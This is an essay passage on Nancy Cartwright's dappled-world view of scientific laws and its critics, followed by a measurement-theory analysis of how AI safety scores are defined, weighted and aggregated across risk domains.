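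The strict rules that make physics precise may also limit its reach. Cartwright mentions the physicist Lord Kelvin, who despised Newtonian mechanics because he thought models made of point masses, rigid rods and springs could never reproduce a world that is mostly soft, continuous and full of friction. She does not go that far. She says the Newtonian models clearly fit the planets and more or less fit cannonballs, but nobody knows whether they fit the vast number of cases that physicists have not managed to treat. Economics is limited for a different reason. Its concepts are concrete, but it has few general principles about how they behave, so economists have to add many special assumptions to derive a result rigorously. Those assumptions are true of very few real economies.

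Cartwright's remaining argument concerns nomological machines, which are shielded arrangements of parts that produce regularities. She claims that whenever people understand why a regularity is reliable, they find such an arrangement behind it, and that the regularity is unreliable if the shielding is poor. This is a reason to expect regularities where there is such an arrangement and to be cautious about expecting them elsewhere.

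### What this implies about unity

In *Against 'The System'*, Cartwright argues only that a world without a single theory covering everything is possible, that there is a good deal of evidence for it, and that the evidence for unity is weaker than it first appears. She does not claim to have shown that no single theory could cover everything. She advises keeping the question out of scientific practice as far as possible. Where that can't be done, she says to "hedge your bets and hedge them heavily", though if she had to bet, she would bet against unity.

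The reach of a law therefore needs support case by case. Cartwright's rule, which Hoefer quotes, is that if all the successes of a theory fall inside some recognisable boundary, and there are good reasons to think that the boundary matters, no one should extend the theory beyond it without a compelling reason. The rule still allows a law to reach very far. Cartwright accepts that there is good evidence for the way physicists add forces together, and that masses seem to attract each other everywhere. She thinks gravity pulls on the banknote too, but she doubts that everything else that moves the note is also a force in the physicist's sense.

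Her practical worry is that people give theories credit for being universal before anyone has shown that they are. In the *Reply*, Cartwright lists projects that she believes get too much attention and money because of how much they promise to cover: the search for a theory of everything in physics, the gene programme in biology, evolutionary psychology and game theory. She would rather judge each proposal on its detailed prospects.

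### Lipton's distinctions

The most useful response to Cartwright came from a largely sympathetic critic. Peter Lipton, in *The Reach of the Law*, his contribution to the symposium, asks what it would actually mean for the world to be dappled. One version is almost beyond dispute. If a law has to be an exceptionless link between properties on the surface of things, then laws obviously hold only in places. Suppose a black box shows a green light and then a blue one. Nobody should conclude that blue will always follow green, because different boxes may have different insides. But this is compatible with a deeper physics that governs the insides of all the boxes. Lipton therefore looks for stronger versions, in which even laws about capacities run out:

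- In pluralist dappling, different regions have different laws, because different combinations of capacities are at work in them. The banknote obeys laws, but they may not be the ones that physicists use for falling balls.
- In anomalous dappling, some regions have no laws at all. Capacities such as gravity still act on the banknote, but they do not combine in any lawlike way, so no law determines its whole path, however deep we look.
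- Agnostic dappling is a claim about knowledge. We have no successful model of the banknote, so we don't know whether laws cover it.

Pluralist dappling conflicts with the view that physics covers everything, but not with the view that everything happens according to some law. Cartwright advocates anomalous dappling, which conflicts with both views.

Lipton doubts that anything strongly supports Cartwright's view. He accepts that capacities interact in complicated ways, as when elastic bands become brittle or drugs lose their potency, but argues that these changes may themselves follow laws. And if interference were enough to abolish laws, there would be none anywhere, because even the best laboratory can't get rid of all friction, dust and gravity. Cartwright replies that perfect regularity does need perfect shielding, but that where there are rules for combining capacities, small disturbances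 usually leave them approximately true. What counts as small depends on the case, since a tiny virus can upset an organism while a hard shove may not affect a heavy machine. She denies that we need a further law to tell which disturbances are small, because engineers can often calculate correctly how much shielding will be enough.

The evidence from scientific failure is no more decisive. We believe a friend who complains of a headache because the friend would not have complained without one. Lipton applies the same test to dappling, asking whether, if the world is in fact dappled, scientists would have built more successful models had it not been. Perhaps they would. But the regions where models now fail might instead have had laws too complicated for anyone to model, and the record would look the same. The argument from scientific success to universal laws has the same weakness. If the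 world is in fact unified, the areas where models work today might have been just as orderly had it been dappled.

Lipton then turns to Cartwright's practical advice, which he calls Construction and Autonomy. She advises people who want control to build arrangements in which laws hold. To understand what happens outside those arrangements, she recommends using methods suited to the subject, without waiting for physics. Lipton finds this advice attractive but argues that it neither depends on the world being dappled nor follows from it.

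It does not need one because a fundamentalist can follow it too. Someone may believe that physical laws fix where the banknote lands and that no one will ever do the calculation. Even if someone eventually does, it may take a long time, and other sciences may offer kinds of understanding that the physics would not. Only what Lipton calls a "crazy fundamentalist" thinks that physics should replace psychology.

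The advice doesn't follow from a dappled world either. The laws of physics could have limits far beyond what physicists have reached so far, in which case it would be sensible to spend a lot of effort on extending them. Building machines also takes work that is easy to miss, because people must first control things outside any machine. Whether it takes less effort to build a machine or to manage the thing in the wild depends on the case, and we can't work it out from the metaphysics.

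Cartwright replied that she agreed with him almost entirely. "The case is still out", she wrote, and she expected it to stay that way for a very long time. She admitted that she sometimes overstates the case for dappling, because the idea delights her and because many people treat the alternative as the only reasonable view. This is a large concession about the metaphysics, but it barely weakens her advice, because anyone who wants different methods for different subjects can argue for them from what is known about those subjects, without showing that the universe lacks a single set of laws.

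### Hoefer's defence of fundamental laws

Hoefer thinks the evidence for universal laws is much better than Cartwright allows, and his best example is the hydrogen atom, which consists of one proton and one electron. Physicists can solve Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, exactly for this atom. The solution shows why the atom is stable, and the differences between its energy levels precisely match the light that hydrogen gives off. A description in terms of capacities does much worse. Opposite charges attract, so one would expect the electron to collide with the proton. We could add that protons and electrons also have a capacity to form atoms, but that is trivial until someone writes down the equation and solves it, which is why Hoefer thinks the mathematical law provides the explanation.

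He then argues that it would be odd if the law held only in the laboratory. The same few kinds of particle make up nearly everything around us, and a hydrogen atom in a measuring instrument is much the same as one in a living room. The simplest hypothesis is that both obey the same law.

In a reply printed after Hoefer's chapter, Cartwright argues that different things influence hydrogen atoms in different places. To apply Schrödinger's equation, a physicist needs a Hamiltonian, an expression that represents the energy of the system and everything that affects it. Hoefer's hypothesis is therefore less simple than it seems, because it assumes that a theory that can represent some of the relevant influences can represent all of them. This is a good reply to the argument from simplicity, but it does not answer Hoefer's challenge to say what capacities would add to the explanation of the hydrogen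 atom.

Hoefer also accuses Cartwright of setting an impossible standard. No one can write down the right Hamiltonian for petrol exploding in the cylinder of a car engine. If we may not believe the equation holds there until someone does, then we may not believe in universal laws until someone has derived chemistry, meteorology and much else from physics. Most fundamentalists never thought humans could do this. Hoefer says Cartwright comes dangerously close to telling people to believe a law only where they can show it holds, which would mean refusing to generalise at all.

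Cartwright denies this. On her account, a theory holds wherever its concepts correctly describe all the relevant features of the situation. That includes many untested cases, both inside and outside laboratories, but far from all cases. So she does generalise, but less far than Hoefer does. We can't use her principle to decide whether quantum mechanics holds for the engine unless we already know whether its concepts capture everything that matters there. Hoefer thinks they probably do, at least approximately, but Cartwright is very sceptical.

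Hoefer and Cartwright are closer on present-day physics than their labels suggest. Hoefer regards quantum mechanics as ultimately false, and he believes in the laws of a better theory that no one has yet found. He concedes in a note that if physics were already finished, Cartwright's view would be more accurate.

### Ruphy and Strevens

The French philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy questions the idea of a nomological machine. She argues that whether something counts as one depends on the question people ask about it. For someone who wants to know roughly where Mars will be next month, for example, the sun and Mars form a well-shielded machine. Someone who wants the exact shape of Mars's orbit over a century has to include Jupiter. No calculation can predict where the Earth will be along its orbit in several hundred million years, because tiny uncertainties about where the planets are today grow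 until the prediction is useless. Since the planets are the same in all three cases, the border between orderly and disorderly regions seems to be partly a product of our questions.

Cartwright could accept much of this. Her definition already requires only that a machine be stable enough, which raises the question of what it must be stable enough for. *Against 'The System'* makes a similar point about acceleration, which must be measured relative to a frame of reference. Cartwright argues there that physicists don't need one correct frame for every purpose. They need only assume, on each occasion, that Newton's laws are true enough in their chosen frame to support the conclusion they want to draw. If we always trust a law for a particular use, we should expect the dependence on questions that Ruphy points out. But this reply defends Cartwright's advice better than her picture of nature.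 If the same planets can be a machine for one purpose and not for another, it is harder to maintain that the patches are simply there in the world.

Michael Strevens disputes Cartwright's inference from patchy science to a patchy world. Cartwright observes that science is a mosaic of largely separate theories and argues that a patchy world best explains this. Strevens argues that a fundamentalist can explain the mosaic equally well, and that science could remain patchy even when empirical inquiry was complete. For example, an economist who wants to know why the price of bread rose would gain nothing from a list of the positions of the bakers' atoms, even if those atoms determined everything the bakers did.

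Gene Callahan's blog post *Getting Streven with the Fundamentalists* (2017) compares Strevens to a religious fundamentalist explaining away the age of dinosaur bones, on the grounds that Strevens treats massive evidence against his view as just what it would predict. I think this is unfair. Strevens only needs to show that the patchiness of science favours neither view, and it favours neither if both predict it.

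Cartwright's answer resembles David Hume's argument about religion. Someone who already knew that a perfectly good God had made the world could think of reasons why it contains so much suffering, but someone who started from the suffering would not infer such a God. Likewise, Cartwright says that if she had independent assurance of universal laws, she could easily explain why the best science is patchy. Without that assurance, she has to judge from the world as she finds it, and she considers a dappled world the wiser bet. In *Dethroning the Queen*, a 2022 book chapter, she adds that she is "hugely sceptical" of claims that physics could account for everything if only scientists were cleverer or had more computing power. She notes that physics has been improving for a long time and still needs a great deal of help from other sciences.

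Strevens would expect that too, so it can't decide between the two views. Hume's argument helps only if a patchy world is the more natural conclusion from a patchy science, which Strevens disputes. But his objection doesn't defeat Cartwright's more modest claim that, if the evidence favors neither side, nobody can cite the unity of the world as a reason to trust a law in a case unlike those where it has worked.

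## Precise and loosely bounded concepts

Many of the things that doctors and governments most want to measure, such as health and poverty, are more like Cartwright's irritability than like electric charge. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016), in *A Theory of Measurement*, explain what it takes to measure either kind. In their view, people measure something only if they assign numbers or categories to it systematically and with good reason, which requires three things:

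- a characterisation, which defines the concept and fixes what belongs to it;
- a representation, which is the form the results take, such as a yes or no, a rank, a number on a scale or a table;
- procedures, which are the rules for getting a result for a particular person, hospital or country.

The three also have to fit together. Suppose a government defines poverty as living on less than $2 a day and records each person as poor or not poor. A census is then a reasonable procedure, but it won't show whether the poor are getting poorer. Cartwright and Bradburn's 2011 version of the theory, also called *A Theory of Measurement*, points out that the number of people counted as poor would fall if money went from the very poorest people to those just below the line. Anyone who objects to calling that a reduction in poverty needs a different representation, and different procedures to match.

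The choice of representation also determines what arithmetic makes sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero on that scale is arbitrary. Ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero. Bradburn and colleagues want anyone who proposes a measure to argue that the concept has the structure the numbers imply. Measurement theorists call such an argument a representation theorem.

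### Pinpoint and Ballung concepts

A pinpoint concept picks out one precisely definable quantity or category. Examples include the mortality rate and being a stepmother, which is definite even though it depends entirely on social relations. Otto Neurath called the other kind *Ballungen*, from the German word for a congested urban area with no clear edge. A Ballung concept combines many loosely related features. Often none of them is essential, and which ones matter depends on what the concept is being used for.

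Quality of life, as doctors use the term, is a loosely bounded concept. It covers pain, mobility, anxiety, depression and more, with no agreed limit. Researchers testing a drug for a neurological disease may look mainly at mobility, while those testing a painkiller look at pain. Both teams may measure well and report that quality of life improved, but nobody can compare the two improvements unless the teams looked at the same features.

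Temperature is a pinpoint concept, though it did not look like one at first. People began with crude and ambiguous ways of ordering things from hot to cold. Even mercury thermometers were hard to check without circularity, because they are accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms, and testing that requires an accurate thermometer. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang has described how scientists gradually solved this problem, using each generation of instruments to correct the concept and the corrected concept to build better instruments. A concept that starts out vague may therefore turn out to be precise.

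Disease seems to differ from heat. Philosophers of medicine have proposed several fairly successful precise definitions of disease but have not agreed on one. Bradburn and colleagues suggest that this is because the everyday concept is a Ballung concept, which people can reasonably make precise in more than one way. This explanation is only plausible, since an observer in the early days of thermometers might have said the same about heat.

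Scientists can sometimes avoid loose concepts by studying something else. The sociologist Max Weber, who influenced Neurath on this point, thought physicists were free to look for concepts that fit into exact laws. Social scientists have less freedom, because people want their help with poverty or disability as people already understand those terms.

### Three ways to represent a Ballung concept

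One option is to narrow the concept to a feature that can be defined exactly. Medical researchers have done this with "race". Epidemiologists define it by regional heritage, which they can link to disease risk, and geneticists define it by patterns of variation in the genome. Each definition suits its field, but the two groups are no longer studying the same thing, so neither can simply borrow the other's results. Narrowing can also leave out much of what people cared about. Cartwright and Runhardt (2014), in *Measurement*, observe that when a country's welfare is measured by income per person, places such as Costa Rica and the Indian state of Kerala look worse off than their life expectancy would suggest.

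Narrowing a concept can reveal causes. Political scientists who counted every civil war that met a standard definition were surprised to find little or no link with ethnic diversity. Nicholas Sambanis then defined a narrower category of wars between ethnic communities over their power relative to the state. He found evidence that diversity makes these wars more likely, an effect that counting all civil wars together had hidden.

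A table keeps more of the original meaning. The European Union's measure of social exclusion, which Cartwright and Bradburn use as their model, has three tiers. The first has seven or eight leading indicators for the whole Union, such as the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who left school early and are not in training. The list is short because non-experts cannot get even a rough picture from a long one. The second tier adds less central indicators, such as overcrowded housing. In the third tier, each country adds indicators that matter locally. Italy counts elderly people who live alone and have no living children or siblings, and Finland counts people waiting for state rental housing.

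A table of indicators makes countries hard to compare. A country that does better than another on every indicator has less social exclusion, and a reasonable verdict may be possible when most of the differences are large and point the same way. But for a large group of countries with mixed results, Bradburn and colleagues hold that there is no fact of the matter about the full ranking. They attribute this to the concept of social exclusion, not to the table.

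An index produces a full ranking by combining the indicators into one number. For example, the Apgar score, which doctors use within minutes of a birth, adds up equally weighted ratings of a baby's breathing, heart rate, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour to give a total from 0 to 10. The drawback of an index is that someone has to choose the weights, and often nothing about the concept determines what they should be. A researcher with money at stake can then look for the weights that give the desired result.

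The Hamilton scale for depression shows how badly a score can weight its components. It turns the answers to 17 questions into a score from 0 to 52. A patient can get up to 4 points for suicidality, where 4 means attempted suicide, but up to 6 for insomnia and up to 4 for fidgeting. So someone who has attempted suicide might score the same on these three elements as someone who is not suicidal but sleeps a little badly and fidgets somewhat. Bradburn and colleagues take the example from the philosopher Jacob Stegenga, who adds that a drug could improve patients' scores just by helping them sleep and keep still, which an ordinary sedative might also do.

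Their other medical case is UKPDS, an influential trial of intensive blood sugar control in people with diabetes. The researchers combined many outcomes into one, including sudden death, heart attack and stroke, and this combined outcome fell by 12% in the patients who had the intensive treatment. Most of the improvement came from fewer referrals for laser treatment of damaged blood vessels in the retina, and there was no significant change in how many patients lost vision. The 12% was correct for the combined outcome but a poor guide to the outcomes that patients fear most.

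Surveying experts about the weights does not necessarily solve the problem. In 2009 the US National Research Council rated doctoral programmes on twenty characteristics, using weights derived from a large survey of academics. Many of the ratings clashed with what people in the field believed about the programmes, so the council added a second measure that took reputation into account, even though it had set out to avoid subjective measures.

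According to Bradburn and colleagues, an index built from a Ballung concept is a new and more manageable concept, and whoever builds it should explain why anyone would want to measure that. One good reason is that the new number helps to predict or explain other things. It then has a place in science and is best treated as a pinpoint concept in its own right, though it still does not measure the original concept.

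### Applying the requirements to model safety

Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller wrote about medicine and social science, not AI, but some AI researchers have adopted similar ideas from social science. *Position* (2025), for example, distinguishes whether a definition captures what people mean from whether a test captures the definition. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of AI benchmarks, not only safety ones, in which more than half had no definition of what they were testing or relied on a contested one.

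Model safety is difficult to characterise. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus about what belongs to the field. Most researchers would agree that it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but in practice many treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend taking the simple definition literally. They are defining a field of research, but if we applied the same idea to a model, safety would cover everything from help with bioterrorism to unfair treatment of job applicants and the electricity used in training. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) also denies that AI safety is a single concept, because what counts as safe behaviour depends on where people use the model.

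The Risk Index, the average of six tests, has the same difficulty. In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety describes the tests as covering "high-risk behaviors", later calls the index a "risk capabilities index", and concludes that the model with the lowest score is the "safest". A model's behavior, capabilities and safety are three different things, and the announcement gives no definition that connects them.

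The representation has a weakness similar to the Hamilton scale's. Because all six tests have equal weight, a model's index falls by about 1.7 points whether it becomes ten points less overconfident about exam questions or refuses ten percentage points more of the dangerous virology questions. There might be a good argument for treating these as equal improvements in safety, but the center does not give one.

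The procedures are the strongest part, since the center runs the tests itself. But a procedure still has to be connected to what it is supposed to measure, as the height of a column of mercury is to temperature. Two of the six tests use text-based games. Before treating a model's behavior in a game as a sign of how it will behave with a company's files, someone has to show that the two are correlated.

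By these standards the Risk Index is a new concept, roughly "average bad behaviour on these six tests". It could still be useful. For example, if models with lower scores caused fewer serious incidents per million uses, buyers would have a good reason to look at the score, whatever it was called. The announcement reports no test of this kind.

### Safety as low expected harm

All of this assumes that safety is a Ballung concept. Many people who work on risk would disagree and say that a model is safe to the extent that its expected harm is low, where expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's severity multiplied by its probability. Möller (2012), in *The Concepts of Risk and Safety*, calls it a common claim that this is the correct measure of risk. If the claim is right, safety is a pinpoint concept that is hard to measure, as temperature once was.

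This view explains why evaluators care about such different things, since a model's capability, propensity, safeguards and exposure all affect how likely or how severe a harm is. It also explains how Anthropic could judge Claude Mythos Preview to be both its best-behaved model and its riskiest. People use the word "safety" loosely, but this is weak evidence against the view, because they once used "hot" loosely too.

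Supporters of the two views could agree on what would count as evidence. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) hypothesizes that AI systems have stable hidden attributes. It proposes that if a measurement model gives consistent and predictive results, this is evidence that such an attribute is real. Bradburn and his co-authors would accept an index as a pinpoint concept on much the same grounds.

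In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, so the money would do far more good elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis might be wrong. Engineers also have to allow for things nobody can give a meaningful probability, such as how people will react to a new design. Drivers with better brakes, for example, have been found to drive faster or brake later.

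A defender of expected harm can reply that the engineer is simply giving some probability to a mistake in the analysis, and that including it makes the lifeboats worth their cost. Hansson doubts that anyone can accurately correct a calculation for the chance that it is wrong. Analysts can put in a guess, and this is often sensible, but two careful analysts may guess differently, and no instrument can show whose guess is closer. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the result may depend mostly on the guess.

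Expected harm also depends on how a model is used. In Yu and colleagues' copyright example, the expected cost rose with the number of users while the model and its failure rate stayed the same. So a model's expected harm has no definite value until someone specifies who will use the model, for what, for how long and with which safeguards.

The most serious difficulty is what to count as harm. Hansson asks of any design, "safe against what?" In his example, engineers are responsible if a bridge collapses, but it is less clear whether a safe bridge must also prevent suicides or stop people from throwing things at the boats below. Suppose two AI models have each been in use for a year and everyone knows exactly what happened. Model A exposed the private data of 50,000 people but injured nobody. Model B exposed no data, but its medical advice led to one death. People could still reasonably disagree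 about which model was safer, even with no unknown probabilities left. Further testing would not settle the disagreement, whereas better thermometers did settle disputes about temperature.

Agreeing on how many privacy breaches are as bad as a death would help, but that is a judgement of value, and Cartwright and Bradburn show how hard such judgements are to settle in public. Experts universally considered the official US poverty measure bad, and the Census Bureau published several alternatives. None replaced it, because any new measure would have made some groups look better off and others worse off, and no one was willing to take the political blame.

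Ordinary usage fits neither view perfectly. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) found that everyday use of these words makes a single definition extremely difficult, and that people rarely use "risk" with a numerical meaning. But they found that people often use "safe" to compare things, which suggests that safety comes in degrees.

"Model safety" as people now use it looks like a Ballung concept, and expected harm looks like a family of pinpoint concepts made by narrowing it. "Expected deaths in the year after release, with the present customers and safeguards" is about as precise as a concept can be, even if nobody can estimate it well. Someone who cares only about catastrophes might reasonably mean little more than that by safety. The problem of comparing harms then mostly disappears, although Hansson's problem about unknown probabilities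 gets worse. A hospital choosing an assistant for its patients would need to narrow the concept differently.

Safety remains loosely bounded even when it is divided into risk domains. Harmful manipulation and loss of control may themselves be Ballung concepts that contain narrower ones.

### How to read a table of results

Bradburn and colleagues point out that scientists make tables for two different reasons. Sometimes they are trying to find one correct value but no single method is good enough, so they report the results of several. With a Ballung concept, they use a table because there is no single correct value to find.

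Suppose three thermometers in a bath read 37, 37 and 41 degrees. The bath has one temperature, so at least one thermometer is wrong, and it makes sense to find out which. The philosopher Hugh Mellor's *Imprecision and Explanation* (1967) considers a different kind of conflict, in which one material is harder than another by some methods of testing and softer by others. These methods are different criteria for what "harder" means, so the conflict cannot be explained by giving each material a range of possible hardness values that overlaps with the other's, as one would with imprecise readings of a single quantity.

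In May 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 had the best result of eight models on the Risk Index's test of wanton harm in text games and one of the worst on jailbreaks. If both tests measure one underlying quantity, at least one of them must be very inaccurate for this model. But both results can be right if the tests measure different parts of a loose concept, because a model that seldom does wanton harm in a game can still be easily led by attackers to break its rules.

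A supporter of expected harm could also read the table's entries as parts of a total rather than rival estimates of it. The entries then need not agree, but they must share a unit and none can be missing. The Risk Index meets neither condition, because its entries are not amounts of harm and it has no separate entry for cyber offence.

The choice between these readings affects how people improve the tests. Designers of psychological questionnaires often drop questions whose answers don't fit with the rest, and Cartwright and Bradburn share a colleague's concern that the remaining questions may no longer measure the original concept. If the Center for AI Safety dropped the text-game test because its results didn't match the others, the remaining results would look more consistent. That would be an improvement if all six tests measured the same quantity, but otherwise the center would only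 have stopped testing for one kind of harm.

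## Combining domain results by averaging and weighting

Even if every safety test were accurate, people could still disagree about which model is safest, because the answer can depend on how they combine the results. In an invented example, testers put three models through tests in three risk domains and record how often each model fails, in percent:

| Model | Biology | Cyber | Deception | Plain average | Worst domain |
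|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| C | 2 | 60 | 10 | 24 | 60 |

Lower is safer in every column. By the plain average, C is the safest model, followed by A and then B. By worst domain score, B is the safest, followed by C and then A. B moves from last to first even though the test results are the same.

In the average, A's good results in biology and cyber partly offset its 80%, which is called compensation. The worst-domain rule allows no compensation, but it discards a lot of information. For example, a model that failed 36% of the deception tests and none of the others would rank below B.

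### Weights as exchange rates

Giving more weight to the domains that matter more does not make the weights measures of importance. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries on things like innovation, explains that the weights in a sum are exchange rates between scores. If biology has a weight of 0.5 and deception 0.25, an improvement of one percentage point on biology offsets a decline of two on deception, whether the model fails 10% of the deception tests or 90%. Equal weights set the rate at one for one, and the handbook warns that they can hide a lack of evidence or agreement about what the rate should be.

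Any of the three models can come out safest, depending on the weights. Equal weights favour C. *HALF* (2025), a method for testing language models for unfair bias, gives severe, moderate and mild areas of use weights of 3, 2 and 1. If we apply those weights, treating biology as severe, cyber as moderate and deception as mild, A is safest with the lowest score, 17.5, ahead of C with 22.7 and B with 35. The weights have to be chosen more carefully to favour B, but 5% on biology, 52% on cyber and 43% on deception would do so. *HALF* justifies its weights by the relative size of the consequences, which is a good reason to weight severe harms above mild ones but doesn't explain why the ratio between them should be 3 to 1 rather than, for example, 30 to 1.

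Changing the weights affects some positions in a ranking more than others. The OECD recalculated a ranking of 23 countries by technological achievement, using five ways of setting the weights. Finland came first every time (once jointly), while Norway ranged from fifth to sixteenth. The maker of a safety score could publish the same check, and readers could then put more trust in the positions that changed little.

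A weighted average can rank one system above another even if it does worse in the most heavily weighted domain. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, gives a short proof. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, higher is better, and the critical dimension has a weight of 0.9. A system that scores 0 on the critical dimension and 1 on everything else gets a total of 0.1, while a system that scores 0.05 on everything gets 0.05. The first ranks higher despite its worse critical score, and a similar pair exists for any critical weight below 1. The proof has limited force because both systems are terrible, and the ranking would be right if a gain elsewhere really did make up for the critical loss. Still, it shows that a good total does not guarantee an acceptable result on the critical dimension.

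### Limiting compensation

The geometric mean is a compromise between the average and the worst-domain rule. To calculate it, we multiply n results and take the nth root, so one very low result lowers the score sharply. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The uneven country would also gain more from improving a weak result. Raising one of its 1s to a 2 would increase its score by 19%, while the even country would gain only 4% by going from 6 to 7 on one indicator.

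We first have to convert the three models' failure rates into pass rates, because low numbers pull the geometric mean down sharply and so must represent bad results. A's pass rates are 95, 95 and 20, which gives a geometric mean of 56.5. B gets 65 and C gets 70.7. C is still first, but B now ranks above A. If we used failure rates instead, A would get 12.6 and B 35, which would make A look safer than B. A model that never failed in biology would get a perfect 0 even if it failed every other test.

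*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for assessing models under the EU's code of practice. The tool leaves some of these choices to the user. It tests a model on each item under several conditions, and the user can have it average either all the scores or only the worst score for each item. Using only the worst scores keeps good results under other conditions from offsetting a bad result on the same item, though good results on other items can still offset it.

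The same tool uses a geometric mean to bring in capability, which most safety scores leave out:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a measure of the model's general ability, and the user sets w. A model with s = 90, c = 40 and w = 0.5 scores the square root of 90 × 60, or about 73. If its ability rises to 80 and its behaviour stays the same, the score falls to about 42. The formula at least accounts for the possibility that a more capable model may be more dangerous, but it doesn't determine what w should be.

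Whether to let a good score in one domain compensate for a bad score in another should depend on how the harm comes about. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) relates non-compensatory scoring to the idea of a limiting factor, where the weakest component limits what the whole system can do. Deliberate misuse can work like this, because a criminal who wants to do damage by any available means will use whichever kind of help the model gives most readily. A good record in the other domains then offers little protection. But if users run into several kinds of everyday error, making one kind rarer reduces the total, so some compensation is appropriate.

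### Rescaling and rank reversal

Real test results come in different units, and even two percentages may not be comparable if one test is much harder than the other. Makers of scores therefore often rescale the results before adding them. A common method sets the best model in each domain to 0 and the worst to 1:

x′ = (x − best) / (worst − best)

For A in biology, this gives (5 − 2)/(35 − 2), or 0.091. A is the best model in cyber and the worst in deception, so it gets 0 and 1 in those domains, and its average is 0.364. C gets 0, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.333, which still puts it slightly ahead.

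Now someone adds a model D, which fails 10% of the biology tests, 5% of the cyber tests and 95% of the deception tests. A no longer has the worst deception result, so its 80% failure rate is rescaled to (80 − 10)/(95 − 10), or 0.824 instead of 1.

| Model | Rescaled average without D | Rescaled average with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.364 | 0.305 |
| B | 0.634 | 0.613 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| D | – | 0.414 |

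Adding D makes A and C swap places, although neither has changed, because rescaling determines how much a point in one domain counts relative to a point in another. Without D, the biology results span 33 points and the deception results span 70, so one point on biology counts as much as 2.1 points on deception. D widens the deception range to 85 points, which raises that figure to 2.6. Deception is A's weakness, so A benefits when deception points count for less. A developer whose model does badly in one domain may therefore gain from a comparison that includes a model that does even worse there.

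Fixed end points would prevent the reversal. If every domain's scale runs from 0% to 100% failure, D can't affect the order of A and C. But this brings back the plain average, and someone then has to defend the assumption that an extra percentage point of failure is equally bad in every domain.

### Dominance

One model dominates another if it is at least as safe in every domain and safer in at least one. A dominates D because it has fewer failures in biology and deception and the same number in cyber. This is the only one of the six pairs of models in which one dominates the other. For example, C is better than A in biology and deception but much worse in cyber.

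Any weighted average that gives every domain positive weight will rank A ahead of D, with or without rescaling. If neither of two models dominates the other, some weights will favour one and some the other. The comparisons that don't depend on the weights are therefore exactly those in which one model dominates the other.

Dominance, where one model beats another in every domain, settles fewer comparisons as the number of domains grows. If results in different domains were unrelated and there were no ties, the chance that one of two models dominated the other would be 1 in 4 with three domains and 1 in 32 with six. Dominance would be much more common if some models were better all round.

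### Tests as voters

Another way to avoid comparing units is to use only the order in which each test ranks the models. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark of this kind as an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. They can then apply a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three models and three tests, no method of turning the separate rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

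- It gives a ranking for every possible combination of test results.
- If every test ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single test decides the overall order whatever the others show.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two against each other.

Methods that award points for each place break the last condition. The OECD gives an example from the mathematician Peter Fishburn, in which seven indicators rank four countries. A country gets 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third, and the totals are 13, 12, 11 and 6. If we remove the last-placed country and recount with 2 points for first and 1 for second, the other three get 6, 7 and 8, which reverses their order.

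The same thing happens with real models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models on a set of world history questions by averaging their places for accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was the least accurate model but faster than Claude 3 Opus. This pushed Claude down a place for speed but not GPT-3.5, which was faster than Llama 2, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude in the overall ranking. They found reversals like this in 44 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

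Arrow's theorem does not apply to plain averages because they use the size of each result as well as the order. D does not change A's average of 30 or C's of 24. But Zhang and Hardt point out that averaging requires a point on one test to be comparable to a point on another. If it isn't, a test with a wider spread of scores can dominate the average, and a gain on an easy test counts as much as a gain on a hard one. They experimented on 18 benchmarks, seven that average scores and eleven that use ranks, and found that the more the tests differed in how they ranked the models, the more the final ranking could shift after trivial changes. One such change was to add random errors to a test's answer key, which lowers the scores but should not change the order of the models on that test.

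Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic, because test results rarely come in every possible combination. They study majority voting, which ranks one model above another if it does better on more of the measures. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that adding or removing other models can't change the result between two models. However, majority voting can produce a cycle. On one set of logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity, so there was no overall order.

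With an odd number of measures, cycles can't occur if the models can be arranged along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each measure has one best point and results get steadily worse on both sides of it. The middle one of any three models is then never the worst on any measure. A, B and C are each worst in one domain, so they don't meet this condition. A majority vote still orders them C, A, B, so the condition isn't necessary.

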